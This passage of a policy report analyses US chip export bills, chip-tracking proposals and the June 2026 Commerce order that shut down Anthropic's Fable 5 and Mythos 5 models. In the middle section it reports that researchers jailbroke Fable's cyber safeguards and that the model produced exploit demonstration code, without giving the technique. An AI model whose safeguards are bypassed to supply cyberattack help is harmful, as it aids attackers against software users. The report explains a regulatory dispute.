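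Altman doubted that the controls would work, but he did not ask the government to lift them and may still have thought them worth keeping. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had called the same controls essential to America's lead. Altman also thought China could probably build capacity for running models faster than the United States could. If he was right, withholding the H20 would achieve less than Anthropic expected. OpenAI and Anthropic had filed similar requests on China in March, but by August their leaders were making different arguments in public.

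### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

The dispute moved to Congress with a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have added conditions to any licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to companies from China and other countries of concern. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced it with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties.

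Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a company in Shenzhen. It would first have to publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. If an American cloud provider asked for 4,000 and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days, Nvidia would have to give it preference, leaving 6,000 for the Shenzhen company.

Before it could export those 6,000, Nvidia would also have to certify that:

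- it had no backlog of American orders for the H20, or for a comparable chip that used substantially similar production or supplies;
- it could not reasonably foresee such a backlog, or a loss of critical production capacity for American customers, in the 12 months after the export;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

BIS would have to refuse an application without the certification.

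The backlog condition could have blocked more sales than the right of first refusal. American companies had little reason to buy an H20, but their unfilled orders for better chips could have stopped its export if both chips drew on the same production. An order would have counted as backlog only if it was documented and the vendor could not fill it within normal commercial delivery times. Because customers in this industry routinely wait many months, lawyers could have disputed what was normal.

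The bill covered a wide range of chips. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, scores about 5,000 on BIS's measure of processing performance, just above the bill's main limit of 4,800. The H20 scores about half as much but exceeds a separate limit on memory bandwidth. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* criticised the bill for including older chips and argued that it would revive key features of the Diffusion Rule.

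The revived version was considerably better for cloud providers than the original. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centres in countries such as Malaysia without the usual licences. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and undergo annual checks. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The bill had no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit for a single foreign country. It also exempted chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use, which may include some of the chips that Amazon and Microsoft design for their data centres.

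### Who backed it

The evidence that Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November 2025, which cited people familiar with the matter. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft. BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* says that Microsoft had publicly backed the bill, while officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it. The Journal also named Anthropic as a supporter. Meta and Google had taken no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

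The cloud companies had a commercial reason to support this bill, whatever their views on Chinese AI, because it put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips. According to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025), they favoured the clause exempting trusted companies. Microsoft's support for a bill that restricted China while easing its own exports was consistent with its opposition nine months earlier to the Diffusion Rule's numerical limits.

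### How the bill left the defence act

Nvidia called the GAIN AI Act needless interference in the market and said there was no evidence that American customers could not get high-end chips on time. That was harder to argue after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an August earnings call that "everything is sold out" and described start-ups scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later distinguished sales of its chips from rentals by cloud companies, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. The distinction is real, because a cloud company can run out of computing to rent even when Nvidia delivers its orders on schedule. But start-ups that rely on renting still face a shortage. *Letter to Congress* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited the August call and rejected the idea that sales to China do not hurt American buyers.

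Opposition to the GAIN AI Act also came from outside the chip industry. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* warned of damage to the global market for American chips. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that some government officials thought the law unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already restrict exports.

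Banks attached the measure to the Senate's version of the annual defence policy act (NDAA), which passed by 77 votes to 20 in October. The House version did not contain it, so supporters had to win over negotiators from both chambers. The White House already opposed the measure, and in September David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had urged Republican senators to drop it. *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, by the law firm Akin, explains that the administration thought it would undermine plans to sell American chips around the world and conflict with recent deals on sales to China.

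Huang met Trump and members of Congress in Washington in early December. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, he also argued that day that differing state laws would hold back AI, so Nvidia was seeking relief from both export controls and state AI laws. Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence act. Eastland describes a lobbying effort against the bill, led by Nvidia and backed by the White House. The effect of Nvidia's campaign is hard to judge, since the administration had its own reasons to oppose the bill and had said so three months earlier.

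In the same month, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. The licensing rule of January 2026 resembled the bill the White House had opposed. It also required exporters to certify that American customers would not lose out, but it did not require them to offer Americans the chips first. Congress took up new chip bills in 2026, and that December Huang told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill.

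### Do chip bans help Huawei?

Nvidia's best argument against the bans was that they would lead Chinese researchers to improve Huawei's software. Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, and Nvidia said that China had half of the world's AI researchers. When those researchers use American chips, they improve the software that runs on them, and other countries that adopt their models have a reason to buy the same chips. If they have to use Huawei's chips, they fix faults in Huawei's software, which makes its chips easier to sell. Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which could pay for Nvidia's research or for Huawei's. A ban also gives Huawei a protected home market without hurting Beijing politically. Huang told members of a House committee in spring 2025 that Huawei was already building AI data centres in third countries.

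In January 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, acknowledged to Fortune (2025) that the controls had alerted China to the importance of chips and encouraged suppliers around the world to avoid American components. But she thought the United States had already suffered these effects and should not reverse the policy.

Anthropic answered with a comparison of chips:

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations a second | Watts | Trillion operations a second per watt |
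|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

Huawei's chips were slightly more efficient than Nvidia's at first, but their efficiency then improved by 14% in five years, while Nvidia's improved by 167% in four. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them and using more electricity, but only if it has enough chips. Anthropic acknowledged that complete Huawei systems built this way could match or exceed Nvidia's.

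These figures are good evidence that Huawei was struggling but weak evidence about the effect of banning the H20. Toner instead attributed Huawei's struggles to its loss of access to TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and its dependence on a Chinese manufacturer about two generations behind. The United States could keep Huawei away from the best factories and machines while still letting Nvidia sell chips to China, which is roughly the policy it followed after the summer of 2025. The table therefore does not refute Nvidia's argument, which was about chip sales.

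Anthropic's second piece of evidence was an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute. Since late 2021, American laboratories had increased the computing used to train their models about fivefold a year, and Chinese laboratories about threefold. At those rates, American training compute would grow 125-fold in three years and Chinese compute 27-fold, increasing the American advantage by a factor of about 4.6. The timing weakens Anthropic's case, because the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the chip controls of October 2022. The controls could not have started it, though they may have prolonged it. Epoch also called at least one of its estimates speculative. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave more direct support when he named the embargo on high-end chips as his company's main constraint.

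Events after the H20 ban ended complicate both sides' arguments. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of the chips before the ban but bought very few once licences were available. As Anthropic had predicted, permission to buy American chips did not end Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Nvidia could reply that Chinese customers learned from the ban not to depend on American suppliers, and it reported tougher Chinese competition that autumn.

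Chinese demand for better chips returned. Nvidia had no revenue from its first H200 licence when it filed its annual report in early 2026, but Eastland reports that the company made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October. Chinese buyers would have had little reason to spend that much if Huawei could already supply enough equivalent chips.

The later figures also weaken the claim that Nvidia needs China to pay for its research. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Its forecast of $108 billion for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing to China. The $2.4 billion it then made there equalled about 2% of that forecast. The software argument is harder to test, because sales figures do not show how many Chinese developers have rewritten their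 code for Huawei's chips.

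## Do the model developers agree on chip tracking and congressional review?

In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the trade association that had opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, because ITI was trying to keep three chip bills out of the annual defence policy act (NDAA). The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the best chips to China and have Congress review other sales. The Chip Security Act would require checks that exported chips have not been diverted. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling China the machines that make chips. Anthropic supports all three bills, Axios reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Nvidia belong to ITI. The main evidence that OpenAI and Google oppose the bills is their ITI membership, which is weak evidence.

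### What Congress would review

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in December 2025, the same month President Trump made his decision on the H200. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says it is modelled on the procedure Congress has used since 1976 to oversee arms sales. In June 2026 Mast filed a revised text for the House's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators later changed some provisions, but the June text shows how the law would work.

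BIS would have to refuse every licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips to China and a few other countries. The ban would cover chips that score 21,000 or more on BIS's TPP measure, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do. It would also cover any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and scores 4,800 or more. Without this second rule, Nvidia could design another chip for China just under the limit, as it did with the H800.

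Older and weaker chips, including the H200 and H20, could still go to China under licence. At least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days in the summer, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed terms. It would also have to certify that:

- the buyer does not and will not support the military, intelligence or surveillance work of a country such as China;
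- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans;
- the sale will not harm the American lead in total installed computing power.

The condition on computing power could block more sales than the waiting period would. Every large order narrows China's gap in computing power a little, so to approve one, officials would have to argue that it was too small to matter.

Congress could stop a licence only by enacting a joint resolution within the 30-day review period. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Mast's original bill gave such resolutions a fast track, but the June text left it out. A president could therefore probably still allow H200 sales, though he would have to tell the committees in advance who was buying and how many. In November 2026, by contrast, the House committee released licensing records for chips that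 officials had approved by May.

The June text would also cancel existing licences and suspend new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It set no deadline for the strategy. BIS could not change the technical limits until two years after that. Curi writes that lawmakers had cut a "review period" from two years to 18 months by September, and that ITI still called it "an eternity". This period is probably the freeze on the technical limits, since the notice to Congress is only 30 days.

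### How a company would track its chips

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a separate filing with the same title as Mast's, contains the Chip Security Act. The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent to any foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify whether the chips have been illegally diverted.

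One option for tracking chips is location software, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network also causes delays. The method also works only if the server can tell that the right chip replied.

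Companies could also use methods that need no software. An inspector could count the chips on site, or an American company could periodically attest that it still had all of them. The attestation would be enough only if Commerce found that the company kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Several clauses address the industry's biggest concerns. The bill would not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" that disables chips remotely, or any change to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met. It would also have to consider looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms. But Commerce would reassess the mechanisms every year from the second year to the fifth and could then require stronger ones.

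The Chip Security Act's duties would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a developer can support the Act without accepting any new rule on its domestic computing.

### Chipmaking machines and rented chips

The MATCH Act deals with China's ability to make its own chips. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give American officials 60 days to list the most important machines and Chinese factories. They would immediately start asking allied governments to adopt controls covering all of China. According to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers would have 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, BIS would have to apply American law to any of their machines that contain American technology.

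The list would include at least immersion lithography machines that print circuits with deep ultraviolet light and tools that etch them at very low temperatures, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. A version of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) considered in committee in April would have made it hard for officials to shorten the list, because to leave out a machine or factory named in the bill, they would have had to explain their method and certify that the government had no information to the contrary.

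Model developers do not buy lithography machines, so the act would affect them only indirectly, by slowing Huawei and the Chinese laboratories that use its chips. It would cost the toolmakers much more. Eastland reports that ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, has told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Liz O'Bagy, who directs federal policy at the trade association TechNet, accepts the aim but doubts that cloud companies could carry it out. They would have to determine who their customers are and where they are, and customers can disguise both. A cloud company in Malaysia might unknowingly rent chips to a firm registered in Singapore whose owners are in Shenzhen.

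By November the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. BIS had also begun requiring licences for some large rental operations. So the policy no longer depended on the separate Remote Access Security Act.

### Who opposed the bills, and on what evidence

On 3 September ITI asked the House and Senate armed services committees to drop the three bills from the NDAA. It argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. Five days later Curi reported Anthropic's departure from ITI. An ITI spokesperson confirmed the reason and called opposition to the bills the "broad consensus position" of its members.

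A group's consensus may not reflect every member's view. Anthropic belonged to ITI when the letter went out, so anyone who inferred companies' views from the membership list would have wrongly counted it as an opponent. The same inference could be wrong about OpenAI or Google.

OpenAI's own statements on tracking partly conflict with ITI's position. In March 2025 it suggested anti-diversion hardware for chips sent to countries with a record of leaks. The Chip Security Act would require no new hardware, but it would apply to every foreign country. OpenAI may have objected to that breadth, changed its mind or simply let ITI speak for it. Google's 2025 complaint about burdens on American cloud providers fits ITI's position better, though that complaint was about the Diffusion Rule.

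Microsoft publicly backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and the AI OVERWATCH Act contained nearly the same exemption for trusted American companies. The exemption gave Microsoft and Amazon a reason to like part of the bill. Neither Curi's article nor the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times in November reports a position on the bills from Microsoft, Amazon or Meta.

The evidence that Anthropic supports the bills is stronger. It also comes from press reporting, but the company gave up a seat in a major trade association over the bills, and the association confirmed that this was the reason.

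ITI had set out its reasons in June before the Senate Banking Committee. Testifying for ITI, Flynn (2026) argued in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* that Congress should not fix technical limits in law for years and try to predict how chips will develop. He wanted lawmakers to give BIS clear direction and endorsed a budget increase of $215 million, or about 90%. His objection to fixed limits is reasonable, because a threshold set in 2026 may cover ordinary chips by 2028. But BIS's discretion also led to the H20 reversals of 2025, and supporters want the bills precisely because they would make the controls harder to change.

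ITI and the bills' supporters disagreed less about chipmaking equipment. Flynn told senators that China used lithography machines from allied countries to make AI chips, and that American toolmakers lost business to foreign rivals that faced looser rules. He asked for controls that allies would agree to. The MATCH Act starts with the negotiations he wanted but lets the United States act alone if they fail, although he had warned that unilateral measures have limited effect.

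### What the bills would mean for data centres abroad

Congressional review would do little to hinder the data centres that Microsoft and OpenAI are trying to build overseas, because it applies to buyers that are located in China or another listed country, or whose owners are based there. Being abroad would not by itself make review necessary for OpenAI's project in the United Arab Emirates or Microsoft's data centres in Malaysia.

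The AI OVERWATCH Act could help model developers through its exemption for trusted American companies. Chips that Microsoft owned and controlled in Malaysia could qualify. Whether OpenAI would benefit is less clear, because the exemption depends on who owns the chips and would not cover those belonging to an Emirati partner. It also requires a company to keep at least half of the computing power it owns in the United States. A company that rents most of its American computing could fail that requirement by building one large cluster abroad.

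Tracking would apply to every foreign site. Microsoft could probably rely on attestations wherever it runs the data centre and handles repairs itself. Where OpenAI shares a project with several partners, they would first have to settle which of them controlled the chips closely enough to vouch for them. If none did, the project would need inspections or location software, and the host government might object to either. The Chip Security Act allows for some of this by requiring Commerce to be flexible in countries with strict privacy or data laws.

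Flynn worried mainly about how the law would look to foreign customers. He said a government mandate to track chips would make American technology seem controlled by Washington, and pointed to a European proposal prompted by fear of an American "kill switch". He called such fears unfounded. The bill's text supports him, since it does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. Foreign customers could still reasonably worry that Commerce would ask for stronger mechanisms later.

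Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups said it would hand markets to Chinese suppliers. Supporters answer that China has few chips to offer. Feith (2026), who testified on the same day as Flynn, cited an estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. That is 43 to 111 times Huawei's output. A country put off by tracking would struggle to equip a large data centre with Huawei chips in 2026. As in the dispute over the Diffusion Rule, these figures do not show what will happen later in the decade.

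Feith's figures do not show that tracking would catch smugglers. Tracking would help detect servers shipped from Singapore to Shenzhen, because the chips' signals would no longer come from the expected location, but it would not expose a Chinese company renting chips that never leave Malaysia. This is why a coalition letter publicised by FDD Action in June asked Congress to restrict remote access as well.

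### Nvidia's campaign and the votes in Congress

Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration in late September to press Congress to drop the chip provisions from the NDAA, according to a Politico report summarised by Asianet Newsable. Their main target was the AI OVERWATCH Act, and they reportedly wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. They argued that overly broad restrictions would help Chinese chipmakers, as Nvidia had argued in 2025. Nvidia also lobbied hard against limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, The Information reported in November.

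Nvidia then weakened the industry's technical case against tracking. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can show American auditors where the processors are. The announcement shows that Nvidia thought location checks practical enough to impose on its customers, though it does not prove that the software can stop a determined smuggler.

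The bills had wide support in Congress long before that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January and the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs both. In July senators included all three bills in their version of the NDAA. The obstacle was the private negotiations over the final text, where the White House can ask for deletions. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bills.

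A scandal involving Nvidia in November made it harder to delete the chip restrictions from the final bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both publicly supported including them after the scandal. It did not lead to a recorded vote on the three bills. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, urged Congress to vote on them separately, which would have put every member on record.

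Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. Eastland's sources told her that negotiators had made few changes. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

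As of 4 December 2026, the three bills were not yet law. Negotiators had not published the final NDAA, and President Trump had not endorsed the chip provisions. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills' chances were good.

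## What happened when export control law was used on an American developer?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the law behind the chip controls against an American AI developer. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before their release.

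### The executive order of 2 June

Trump nearly signed an earlier version of that system in May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony and called it off about three hours before it was due to start, according to Lawfare. Trump said the draft might get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that technology billionaires had lobbied him not to sign.

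The executive order the president signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help officials pick those partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

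The order did not create a compute threshold, because its test measured what a model could do. It also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence for releasing one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June credited this clause to David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who thinks licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator. But the clause did not remove any power that the Commerce Department already had under other laws.

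### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that his researchers had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials in several calls that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic told her that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

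The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

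On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, and allowed access for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's. Fable stayed unavailable until he withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. By then the company had promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing for official tests. Some of these commitments continued existing work and others were new. The executive order had not called for any developer to supply staff or computing.

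### How a private letter became a shutdown

BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but that the breadth of this order is unprecedented.

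The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed exports" doctrine. Under BIS's regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer from India on a temporary work visa reads controlled chip designs in Texas, her employer has exported them to India. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

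A chipmaker can comply with such a rule fairly easily, because it knows its engineers and can check their papers. Anthropic was selling an online service to hundreds of millions of people, and to comply it would have had to know the nationality of the person behind every request, starting that evening. Many users reached Fable through software that other companies had built on it, which sent requests automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a business could break the rule if a foreign contractor used an internal tool that called the model.

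Chip controls do not have this effect at home. Nvidia can refuse an order from Shenzhen and still sell to customers in Texas. R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as there are with chips. The June order is therefore little evidence of whether chip controls work. It concerned access to a finished model and did not depend on how much computing Anthropic had used to train it.

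### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In a later post, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of them produced the same demonstration.

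If those tests are right, the order kept very little from a Chinese hacker. But Anthropic ran them itself, with a flagship product at stake, and the government did not publish an evaluation to compare them with. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said that assessment was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

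The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had revealed with what other models could do. An official told Axios that the government was worried about Mythos because it was more capable than anything else on the market, and Anthropic agreed that Mythos was the best model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government thought even a small gap in the safeguards mattered because it could give users access to those capabilities. Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost every new release.

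Some observers suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its own new model, which suggests that officials had wider worries about cyberattacks, although this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

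### What lawyers made of the authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the second concern some factual basis, but that concern does not explain why the ban also covered civilians in Canada.

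A more basic problem is whether using a model online is an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible on its face and distinguished three things it might be controlling:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question. A control on them would mainly have hit Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.
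- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. To justify banning every answer, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.
- **Any use of the model.** The order had this scope, and it has the weakest support in past practice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because existing law did not clearly cover such use. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled model weights, let customers use models online.

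The best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by analogy with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export.

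Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so the company no longer needed an urgent ruling.

### Fewer safeguards than a statute

The order's legal basis was doubtful, but Anthropic obeyed within hours rather than risk prosecution while it argued. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had skipped an interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence he had, whether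 other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A well-drafted licensing law would settle most of those questions before anyone used it.

Anthropic did not object to a government veto in principle. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. On the night of the shutdown, the company repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a "statutory process". Its own draft federal law includes a court-approval clause, whereas Lutnick could act without a court's approval.

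Anthropic had asked in 2025 for export restrictions on some model weights, but not for controls on ordinary use. It continued to support chip controls after the June order, backing the chip bills in September.

### Other developers wanted a formal process

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American developer before a release. OpenAI complied the next day by giving the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of arrangement should not become "the long-term default", and that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process.

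OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further tests by CAISI. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026). A White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted" and cited the executive order. The official was formally correct, but OpenAI had agreed to the limits while its main competitor's best model was offline, and it could reasonably have feared the same treatment.

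Executives at leading AI companies told Politico that this improvised oversight did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, notes that their industry had donated heavily to Trump, hoping he would leave AI alone. The report is good evidence of the industry's mood, but it cannot show which donors changed their minds because the executives were anonymous. A policy adviser who works with the big labs said companies were "walking on eggshells", which would explain why so few complained by name.

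In PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, asks on the record for a formal process in place of one-off licences. That process could be voluntary, and so could the repeatable process OpenAI requested. Anthropic went further and asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to every frontier developer, though it offered to work on a voluntary standard in the meantime. None of the three asked for a duty triggered by training compute.

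The administration had finished its voluntary testing framework by early August, according to Gioino (2026). Kessler had already told the House committee that BIS could limit the spread of a company's models if it ignored the voluntary route. He said the industry now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to do this.

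## What have developers said about rules triggered by training compute?

Frontier developers have seldom criticized the compute threshold itself. In their letters on American bills, they objected mainly to the duties that apply above it, or to a state rather than Congress imposing them. Much of the criticism of training compute as a measure came from academics and California's governor.

### The main rules

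| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Who is covered | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing or planning such models; owners of very large clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results |
| BIS reporting rule (proposed September 2024, never in force) | 10²⁶ for a training run; 10²⁰ a second for a cluster | Any American person or company above either limit | Notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days |
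| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Developers, with separate duties for operators of large clusters | Adopt a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor, withhold a model that poses unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning | All developers above the threshold, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each model and report serious incidents; larger companies also publish and follow a safety framework |
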